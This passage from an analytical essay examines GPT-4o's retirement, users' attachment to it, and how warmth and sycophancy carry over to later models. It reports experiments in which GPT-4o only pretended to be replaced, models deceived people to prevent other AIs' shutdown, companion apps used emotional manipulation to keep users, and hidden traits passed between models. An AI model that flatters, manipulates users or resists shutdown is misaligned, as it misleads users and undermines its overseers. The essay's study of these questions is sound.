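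A small population also makes it easier to explain each decision separately. What OpenAI said, what GPT-4o cost to run and how many subscribers complained can help explain why the company gave way over the model in August but not in February. Saying that GPT-4o had high fitness in August and low fitness in February would add nothing to that explanation.

Selection in the full sense is more plausible in populations much larger than the menu of a chatbot app. Preference training, for example, can select among a great many replies, though a developer still chooses the raters and decides how much their preferences count. People can also make any number of variants of a model whose weights are public, or of a persona whose instructions they share.

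Companies release too few models for statistics to separate the effects of attachment from luck, but the history of a single model might. If a company's records showed that it had made a successor warm because users were attached to the previous model, that would be good evidence that attachment caused the warmth, even with only two models.

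## How traits that users favour reach later models

A developer can pass warmth from one model to the next by copying it on purpose, training on users' ratings, or reusing text that an older model wrote. Users can also carry it to another model themselves. People who are attached to a chatbot and people who merely like it can both influence most of these routes, and the evidence rarely separates the two groups.

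### Deliberate copying

OpenAI has come close to saying that it made later models warmer because users missed GPT-4o. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, OpenAI wrote that feedback from subscribers who had wanted the model back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The changes it listed were a better personality, more help with creative ideas and more ways to customise ChatGPT, including settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

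A developer doesn't need the old model's weights to copy a trait this way. Its staff can describe the style they want, collect replies in that style, and reward the new model for writing similar ones. They can also put the description in the system prompt, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. OpenAI hasn't said how it changed GPT-5.1.

OpenAI had a reason to stress the link, because it was explaining why customers no longer needed GPT-4o. But the timing supports its account. Within days of the August protest, Sam Altman promised a warmer GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 followed about three months later.

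Competition gave OpenAI another reason to make ChatGPT friendlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. According to four employees, he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This competitive pressure might have led OpenAI to make GPT-5.1 warmer even if nobody had grieved for GPT-4o.

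The feedback OpenAI described was also mostly about creative work and style. Attached users probably gave some of it, but OpenAI could have described it the same way if it had listened only to people who enjoy a friendly chatbot without being attached to it.

Developers can easily block this route, since a trait passes on this way only if they decide to copy it. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-5 less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to challenge delusional thinking, even though GPT-4o was the default in the world's most popular chatbot. A warmth setting also lets OpenAI keep a trait available without giving it to everyone, since people who never open the settings get the default OpenAI chooses.

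### Ratings and product tests

The flattery that appeared in GPT-4o in April 2025 came partly from training on what users liked. OpenAI didn't plan it, and the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened.

OpenAI first trains a model on good replies written by people or by existing models. In preference training, it then uses several reward signals to score the model's own replies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The model's character therefore depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

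For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply, so their ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

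Suppose an honest reply scores 6 on the main signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 4 and 8. If the ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest reply wins by 5.9 to 4.4. At 40% the two tie, and at 50% the flattering reply wins by 6 to 5.5. A developer could therefore raise the weight of the ratings several times without changing which reply wins, and then reverse the result with one more small increase. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its own.

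The results of OpenAI's automated pre-launch evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions of a product. The small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

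The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, which it considered a safety concern. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, which a forum user copied into the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

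Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version called HH internally, and four employees said that people were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and did too much to keep them talking, but OpenAI released it.

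OpenAI's own account fits this report. The company says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, and admits that it launched the update because of positive signals from users. But OpenAI doesn't mention return visits in this case, and the employees gave no figures. The evidence that HH brought people back more often is reasonably good, but nobody outside the company knows how large the effect was.

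Some of the flattery stayed after OpenAI withdrew HH because it came with skills that the company wanted. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. GG may also be the March 2025 version that the opensource4o coalition later asked OpenAI to publish.

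Neither the ratings nor the test directly measured attachment. A thumbs-up records what someone thought of a single reply, and people in an A/B test have had little time to become attached to a new version. Return visits are a closer measure, but people also come back out of habit or because a product is useful. Kirk and colleagues found that liking and attachment can even move in opposite directions.

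Attached users are also a small group. OpenAI examined a sample of conversations after it released GPT-5 and estimated that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Even if each of them rated replies 20 times as often as everyone else, they would supply only about 3% of the ratings. Training on ratings therefore mostly passes on traits that ordinary users like. It could still produce a model that people become attached to, because a warm manner contributes to both high ratings and attachment.

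A developer can weaken this route by giving ratings less weight, but it first has to notice which traits the ratings are spreading. After April, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release. It also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Attached users seem especially likely to volunteer, so this phase could give them more influence than they have in an ordinary A/B test.

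Complaints don't always favour the warmer model. HH did well with test users, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it and helped get it withdrawn within days. Less than four months later, users who protested over GPT-5 favoured the warmer model.

### Companions that users rebuild

Users can also try to pass on a model's manner themselves. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune shortly before GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, reported that some people were setting up their own versions through the API, which still offered the model. They used the original GPT-4o "to train" the replacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't say how many people tried this or how well their versions worked.

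If Ana moved her companion Wren to another company's model, she could try to keep Wren's manner as well as the name and memories. She could include some of GPT-4o's best replies as examples in Wren's instructions, and the new model could imitate them as well as its training allows. Or she could use her saved chats to fine-tune a model whose weights are public. This would change the weights, so the model would tend to write like GPT-4o even without examples in its instructions.

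Fine-tuning can work with an amount of data that one person could collect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made five models noticeably warmer with 3,667 pairs of messages and replies. Four of the models had public weights, and the smallest of these was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the change came in the first two passes through the data. If Ana sent Wren 20 messages each evening and Wren replied to each one, she would collect that many pairs in about six months.

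But these researchers wanted general warmth, and they judged success by a score for warm language. A model could learn to sound friendly from Ana's chats without learning Wren's timing or sense of when to tease her. One user quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that every model can say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

Attachment is a more direct cause here than in the other routes. Someone who just likes friendly chatbots can choose another one, and is unlikely to put in the work of fine-tuning a model. Those who do are mostly trying to keep a particular companion, as were the Soulmate users who recreated theirs elsewhere.

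A rebuilt Wren would usually have only one user, so although it would bring some of GPT-4o's manner to another model, it wouldn't make chatbots in general any warmer. That would happen only if people shared and adapted one another's versions, which the Fortune article doesn't report anyone doing.

OpenAI can block only part of this route. It is already closing the API snapshots, and it can restrict what developers build with its tools. In 2021, after an internal argument about Replika, which had been running on its technology, OpenAI barred developers from using those tools for "adult content". It cannot control text that Ana has already saved or a public model running on her own computer.

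### Text written by earlier models

A new model can learn a trait from text that an older model wrote. OpenAI has said that it trains on replies from "existing models" as well as from people. If a warm model wrote some of those replies, its successor would learn warmth from them, much like Ana's fine-tuned Wren. This can also happen by accident, because developers train on text from the web, and chatbots write more and more of it.

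A developer could try to prevent this by removing the affectionate replies. In 2025, however, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can sometimes pass through text in which it never appears, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before this training.

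Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only when the student started from the same base model as the teacher or from one that behaved very similarly. On this evidence, a love of cats could pass between two versions of GPT-4o but probably not from GPT-4o to another company's unrelated model. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on a substantially different base, such hidden signals probably would not have passed on GPT-4o's warmth.

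The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in models with public weights only when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small addition to the original weights and leaving those weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty system prompt.

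Even so, a hidden trait can last for many generations under favourable conditions. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to favour owls, then used lists of numbers it generated to train a fresh copy of the same base model. They repeated the process with each new model for ten generations. The original model mentioned owls in all its answers, the first student in 56% and the tenth in 21%. After the first student, the share fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value with each generation.

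These averages come from three chains of models, and the researchers chose two of the starting models because most of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed most of its answers and the trait disappeared. All the students started from the same base model, but a company may change the base model when it releases a new generation.

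Companies also train on far more text than most of these experiments use, which could make hidden traits clearer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 1,000 to 40,000 examples from teachers that each favoured one of 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite gained more than any other animal in only 2 of the 16 cases, and students often moved towards a related animal instead, such as a lion rather than a tiger. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favourite gained the most in 14 cases. A developer that checks only a small sample of training data could therefore miss a trait that appears in the finished model.

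More recent work suggests that traits can sometimes pass between models with different bases when the teacher writes ordinary sentences. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one that would risk harming people to reach a goal and one that would avoid that risk. Both teachers answered the same science and knowledge questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train smaller models from other developers, including IBM's Granite. In tests that set a business goal against people's safety, Granite avoided the harmful choice 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the other one.

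The same experiment with a different pair of teachers, made from a Mistral model, had weaker effects and left almost no difference between the Granite students. The experiment also concerned willingness to risk harm, not warmth. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a trait can't pass from one model family to another.

Tang and Yen also tried to block the transfer. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of the positions in their answers, and leaving those positions out of the training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to under 10. A developer would struggle to do the same with GPT-4o's text, because finding those positions would require a matching model without the unwanted trait. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect, and further safety training after the transfer didn't fully remove it.

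Developers therefore have less control over this route than over deliberate copying. They can choose which models write their training data, but they can't easily tell which other traits that text passes on. There is no public evidence that GPT-4o's warmth reached a later model in this way, and none of these experiments tested warmth.

Users' attachment to a model has at most an indirect influence on later models through the text it writes. A model that more people use writes more text, and GPT-4o wrote a great deal as ChatGPT's default, mostly for people who had no special bond with it. Attached users may add more than their share through long conversations and posts that quote the model. This would affect a later model only if a developer trained it on that text, and it would learn equally from replies that nobody had cared about.

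### Whether GPT-4o's warmth survived

Campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Three OpenAI models went through each conversation five times, and an automated judge scored their 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

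| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that the judge considered unsafe, and both of those differences are too large to be due to chance. The result the researchers considered most critical for safety came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. The researchers had expected GPT-4o to do better on empathy, so they weren't simply confirming their own view.

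But the test could easily have missed what users noticed. Every model's system prompt included the instruction "Be warm", which would tend to hide differences in how warm the models are without it. All three models also scored close to the maximum, which left little room for differences in their scores. The first author's company makes the automated judge, and nobody had compared the judge's scores with those of human experts.

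The choice of models is a bigger problem. The study used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024, not the version people used in ChatGPT in 2025. Its newest model was GPT-5-mini from August 2025, a small model that predates the changes OpenAI says it made in response to GPT-4o's users. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 recovered what people missed. And if GPT-5-mini was as empathetic as GPT-4o, the protest can't be the reason, because OpenAI had trained the model before the protest began. Empathetic replies may just be common among recent chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that the typical 2025 model was already fairly friendly.

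The researchers suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because it was less consistent than GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o's empathy scores did vary slightly more, but o4-mini's varied more than either model's, and o4-mini had no comparable following. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI aiming o4-mini mainly at programmers, though it was also available in ChatGPT.

Users may also have missed the flattery rather than the empathy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating, but a chatbot can recognise someone's distress without agreeing with everything they say. OpenAI may have kept the empathy and removed some of the flattery, and a person who had enjoyed both might well call the result cold.

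The continuing campaign for GPT-4o doesn't show whether later models kept its warmth. Some people still wanted GPT-4o after OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which could mean that the newer models were less warm. It could also mean that those people were attached to GPT-4o itself, and even a perfect copy of its manner might not have satisfied them. A better test would have long-time users talk to the 2025 version of GPT-4o and each of its successors without being told the models' names. If they couldn't tell the models apart, the manner had survived. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI no longer offers that version.

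### What comes with warmth

A developer that passes warmth on to later models may pass on other traits with it. The published version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compared five models, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, before and after warmth training. The researchers asked the models factual and medical questions and tested whether they would repeat common falsehoods or promote conspiracy theories.

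Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down said that the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed.

The training process itself doesn't seem to cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, errors rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by up to 13. Apart from the smallest model on one test, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

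The experiment didn't measure liking or attachment, so it can't show that the warmth people become attached to always has this drawback. It does suggest that OpenAI took on a difficult task when Altman promised a model warmer than GPT-5 but less annoying than GPT-4o. If users reward warmth and developers train for it in the usual way, later models may become more sycophantic even though nobody wants that.

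Adding warmth through instructions may cause fewer errors than adding it through training. In the 2025 version of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to tell two of the original models to be warm, without further training. Errors rose less, and less consistently, than they did with training, though the increase still reached 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs. If OpenAI's warmth setting works through instructions, it might have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test it.

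Developers may also be able to separate the traits by changing the training data. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang investigated whether the problem comes from warmth itself or from the examples used to teach it. They rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the examples show kindness towards people without simply agreeing with them.

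## Whether a model helps to bring about its own defence

A model's warm manner may also lead people to defend it when its developer tries to retire it. VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that some researchers saw this in the protests over GPT-4o, which had pleased so many people that it seemed from the outside to be "defending itself" through them.

### The argument in four premises

The claim needs four things to be true:

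1. OpenAI's training rewarded replies that people liked.
2. Those replies made some users attached to GPT-4o.
3. Attached users campaigned against its removal.
4. The campaign kept the model in service for longer.

There is some evidence for each premise. OpenAI has admitted that users' ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. The second premise, that a friendly manner can cause attachment, is less certain. Kirk and colleagues showed that it can, but the effect was modest and they tested one of Meta's models rather than GPT-4o. Attached people certainly joined the campaign, but so did people who had lost a tool or objected to losing a choice. The campaign kept GPT-4o available for six more months, but attachment may not have been essential, since OpenAI restored o3 as well.

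Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that GPT-4o was trying to survive. A television series can be saved in a similar way. Its writers keep whatever test audiences enjoy, viewers grow fond of the characters, and a letter-writing campaign leads the network to renew it. The series helps to cause its own renewal without having any aim of its own.

### Roon's case against GPT-4o

The best-known critic of GPT-4o's defenders is an OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon. The August protest had already alarmed him. In a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*, he wrote that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me" and that he hadn't appreciated the scale of the "strange things going on" until OpenAI tried to withdraw the model.

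On 6 November 2025 Roon went further, writing, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." An aligned model is roughly one that reliably acts as its developers intend and in its users' interests. Roon later deleted the post, but Wu preserves its wording. Wu confirms that Roon works at OpenAI, using a public statement of July 2026 whose signatories had to prove where they worked. VentureBeat reports, without quoting him, that Roon apologised for the phrasing but stood by his reasoning.

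As VentureBeat summarises that reasoning, GPT-4o's training made it prone to flatter people, mirror their emotions and reinforce their delusions, which could feel like care. Roon saw the intensity of the campaign as a further sign of trouble. He thought GPT-4o gave people what they wanted so reliably that they fought its retirement.

People would also defend a model that was good for them, so a campaign to save a model may be only weak evidence that it harms them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all popular chatbots harm their users overall, and that users would campaign to save 80% of the harmful ones and 60% of the others. Learning of a campaign to save a chatbot would then raise the probability that it is harmful from 50% to only 57%. Users' devotion is strong evidence of harm only if harmful models attract much more of it than helpful ones, and nobody has shown that they do.

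GPT-4o's behaviour gives Roon's verdict better support. The model flattered people, and in one test it often missed warning signs from a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. However, the same study, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, also scored how well each model kept appropriate limits with users, including one who wanted a romance and one who tried guilt-tripping. GPT-4o averaged 9.91 out of 10, compared with 9.83 for o4-mini and 9.89 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences could be due to chance. This is slight evidence against the idea that GPT-4o was unusually willing to encourage dependence. It doesn't settle whether the version people fought over in 2025 was, because the researchers tested an older one and told it to be honest about its limitations.

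Roon has also acknowledged the other side's case. He wrote that very depressed people had told him that talking to a chatbot, almost always GPT-4o, kept them from an even darker place. He thought this was probably good, unless it replaced something better in the long term.

### By-product, selected trait or goal

People who say that GPT-4o defended itself could mean any of three things, which require different evidence.

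| Reading | Why the model has defenders | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Training for likeable replies also made people attached | The four premises |
| Selected trait | Models that attract defenders leave more successors like themselves | Later models attract defenders because people defended earlier ones |
| Goal | The model acts to stay in service | It encourages a defence more when this would help it survive |

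The by-product reading fits what OpenAI has said about its training. Users' ratings and product tests did not have to reward a model for avoiding retirement to produce one that people would miss.

Selection could explain why later models have the traits that attract defenders, but not why GPT-4o itself attracted them, since it had those traits before anyone campaigned for it. The protest may well have helped to pass some of GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5.1, but OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 without a reprieve, so any warmth it inherited didn't bring the protection that warmth had supposedly brought GPT-4o.

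To show that GPT-4o had a goal of staying in service, one would first have to show that it knew OpenAI planned to retire it. Its training data ended well before OpenAI announced the retirement, so it could learn of the plan only during a conversation, from a user's message or a web search, for example. A researcher could tell the model in some chats that OpenAI was about to retire it, and in others that a different model was about to be retired. If it urged people to protest mainly when told of its own retirement, even with users who had shown no interest in saving it, that would be evidence of a goal. Transcripts in which GPT-4o tells a grieving user that it wants to stay are much weaker evidence, because a sycophantic model would say this to anyone who hoped to hear it.

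The published tests of self-preservation do not examine whether a model wins users' support. *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* describes an experiment by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. He told GPT-4o to play ScubaGPT, a program that divers rely on for safety, and said that he wanted to replace it with safer software. The model could carry out the replacement or only make the user think it had. It chose to stay in up to 72% of cases, according to *GPT-4o Shows Signs of Self-Preservation, Raising Questions*, a blog post by the software company Eastgate Software. The experiment suggests that GPT-4o would sometimes put a character's survival above a user's safety. But Adler gave the model its role and both options, and neither option involved winning a user's support.

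Researchers at two University of California campuses found that newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, deceived people to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems without being told to, according to the OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026). The researchers were cautious about the reason. Fortune (2026) reports that the models could be imitating how people protect one another in the text they learned from, or could have a general aversion to harming other agents. These results make it less far-fetched that a model might one day recruit its users, but they aren't evidence that GPT-4o did.

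GPT-4o's training also gave it little opportunity to learn how to influence someone over a long period, according to a reader's comment on *Persona Parasitology*, an essay about chatbot characters that spread online. The reader argued that training for engagement could easily teach a model to produce vaguely spiritual text for people who respond to it, but that teaching it to change someone's personality over months would require rewards that connected many conversations. The reader thought a version of GPT-4o that could do this reliably was still science fiction.

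### Personas that ask people to spread them

Some chatbot personas appear to recruit people. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) reports a recurring story from a search of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. A user announces that a persona has "awakened", usually in GPT-4o, and begins posting its writings. The two then start a project together. Many share "seeds", short prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chats, or "spores", saved texts that can restore a particular persona. Others campaign for AI rights. Some publish manifestos with the stated aim of getting their ideas into the training data of future models.

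Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas, after the symbol they use most, and calls a persona parasitic when it spreads and also harms its user, for example by encouraging false beliefs. The pattern was almost absent before January 2025 and became much more common around the start of April. Lopez suspects the cause was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in late March, and perhaps also the memory feature that followed it.

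The evidence comes from people who chose to post. Someone whose persona never suggested going public would not appear in it, so it can't show how often personas ask people to spread them. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Even 70,000 would have been only one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users that August. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* recounts the same search, so it isn't independent evidence.

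Lopez also found few transcripts of how a persona first appeared, and in those the user had often asked for one by starting with a seed prompt, a text designed to awaken a persona. Without the full conversation, nobody else can tell whether the model or the user first proposed a manifesto. Lopez tried a few seed prompts and about half worked, even on GPT-5. This shows that personas are easy to produce on request, but not that they often appear without one.

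Readers also questioned the claim of harm. One quoted the post's statement that most cases were "clearly parasitic" and asked what data supported it. The post now says only that most cases seem parasitic to Lopez. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (Nyx, 2026) disputes two of the post's claims but praises the fieldwork, which nobody else had done in such depth.

Lopez thinks these personas most likely spread without any human or machine intending it, but does not rule out a goal. People with very different interests ended up posting about the same symbols, which looked to Lopez like the work of an agent. Lopez had also thought GPT-4o's return in August was luck, but was no longer sure.

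A common source in the training data could explain the shared symbols just as well. One commenter noted that Claude Sonnet 4 drifted towards similar themes, although its training data probably ended before people began posting GPT-4o's talk of spirals. If two companies' models developed the same imagery independently, both may have learned it from older mystical writing.

*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes well beyond this evidence. It states that GPT-4o created a religion "to propagate itself through human hosts" and credits Lopez with establishing the record, but Lopez's own best guess involves no such purpose. The post also treats the persona and the model as the same thing. Lopez found that users often carried their personas to other companies' models, frequently at the persona's suggestion. This helps the persona outlast GPT-4o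 but does not help keep GPT-4o in service.

Another commenter objected that the parasite comparison ignores why people take part. If someone believes that a persona is conscious and in danger, spreading its messages may be misguided altruism. Lopez replied that the users' motives don't affect whether the persona behaves as a parasite. Those motives still help explain the spread, because people decide what to post. Lopez accepts that campaigning for AI rights usually matches something the user already valued.

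*Persona Parasitology* tries to turn the comparison into predictions. It argues that what gets copied is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be entirely sincere about wanting peace and friendship while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm users. The essay also predicts that harm depends on how a pattern spreads. A pattern that persists through a long private relationship needs the user to stay well enough to keep talking, while one that spreads through manifestos in training data needs the user only until they upload the manifesto. If this is right, Ana's companion Wren, whom she has never posted about, should be among the less harmful kind.

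A trait that spreads because it wins people's help is most likely to be found in seeds. A seed with an instruction to pass it on will probably reach more people than one without, as with a chain letter. Showing this would require counts of how often people copied each kind, which Lopez doesn't provide. *Persona Parasitology* proposes a broader check. If selection is strong, distinct variants suited to different routes should appear by late 2026. If the personas still look much alike by then, that would count heavily against the theory. The essay notes, however, that there may have been too few rounds of copying by that date, and that frequent model retirements could eliminate many variants.

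*Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* argues that intent hardly matters. It compares such systems to a fungus that makes an ant climb to a good height for releasing spores. The result for the ant is the same whether or not the fungus is conscious. This is a fair point about harm, but intent does matter to the remedy. If the behaviour is a by-product of training, a developer would fix it by changing what training rewards, but a model that was pursuing its own survival might work around the change.

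### Companion apps that plead when users leave

There is firmer evidence that chatbots on companion apps try to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged the replies.

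Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of their replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never used manipulation. About a third of the manipulative replies implied that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth suggested that leaving would hurt the companion.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye, and the researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

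| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

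The pleas kept people talking mostly by making them curious or annoying them enough to answer back. Guilt apparently wasn't a reason, and enjoyment had no measurable effect. Guilt might matter more in a real relationship, since these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes. But open neediness also made people much more willing to quit, so begging would be a poor way for a model to defend its service. All of these effects lasted a minute or two, far less than a campaign of several months.

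De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies come from training, from the developer's instructions or from side effects of tuning. A companion might plead because its developer told it to, or because the model learned from fiction that lovers plead. Either way, companies that earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising have a motive for such replies. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that focuses on well-being, shows that companies can avoid them. But it differs from the other apps in many ways, so we can't identify the cause by comparing them.

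Other users may also be a source of clinginess. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters that the apps displayed, and Character.ai advertises millions that its users created. Some users may have written clingy characters on purpose, and if people prefer them, those characters would rise to the top of the list. Clinginess would then be selected because it holds people's attention. Comparing popular characters with obscure ones could test this, but the study doesn't do so.

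Whatever the source of these replies, the company can measure them and decide whether to keep them, so it is responsible for them in a way that the model isn't. The study also left out general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. The closest evidence about GPT-4o is the complaint from OpenAI staff that the HH version did too much to keep people talking.

### The users' answer

Campaigners reject the idea that the model did their thinking for them. In the #keep4o movement's press release, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, they accuse OpenAI employees of openly mocking paying customers and say that roon aimed his November post at a user in visible distress. They also accuse the company of hypocrisy, arguing that its marketing encouraged emotional bonds and its staff then ridiculed the people who formed them. As evidence of the marketing, they cite Sam Altman's one-word post "her".

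Other evidence supports part of their answer. Platformer pointed out during the August protest that people without any delusions can form powerful bonds with these models. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people with ChatGPT companions steer them, and try to recover them when the company changes a model or adds restrictions. These users found such changes more disruptive than other people's disapproval. They were shaping the relationship as well as responding to it, though someone can put skilled work into a relationship that is bad for them.

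It is harder to tell whether GPT-4o was good for its defenders, and their sincerity doesn't settle the question. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, some participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less. Most participants didn't follow that pattern, so outsiders can't use it to dismiss a particular user's account. Someone who says that GPT-4o helped them through panic attacks might be right, and evidence about their health would test that claim better than the strength of their feelings.

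Many of the campaign's reasons don't depend on users' bond with the model. If subscribers deserve more than fifteen days' notice, they deserve it even if the person who says so is infatuated with GPT-4o. A novelist's claim that its dialogue was better can be tested in a blind comparison. The charge of manipulation is strongest when a user's only reason for keeping the model is that it cares about them, because training could produce that impression whether or not it was true.

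Even then, learning where a feeling came from may not change it. Ana might read that raters' choices probably made Wren warm, and answer that her friends' charm has causes too. Calling her manipulated adds little if she still wants Wren after learning how the warmth arose and that it may make Wren's answers less accurate, but the charge has merit if learning this would change her mind.

OpenAI can't easily argue that its customers' fondness for a model shows only how well the model caters to them, because it relies on their preferences itself. It released HH, for example, partly because test users liked it. The same argument would apply to the ratings OpenAI uses in training.

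## How much say attached users should have, and what developers now do

OpenAI trains its models on users' preferences, so it can't dismiss those preferences. But this doesn't establish whether it owed the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o an explanation, more time, a good substitute or the model itself.

Campaigners asked for all of these. In Wu's collection, 27,560 posts contained at least one demand. About 46% of them contained demands for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% for it to keep or restore GPT-4o, 12% for fairer notice or better replacements, and only 1% for compensation or other redress. These shares are approximate because Wu hasn't yet tested how reliably GPT-4o mini sorted the demands, but they suggest that OpenAI could have met many of them without running the model indefinitely.

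### The case for yielding

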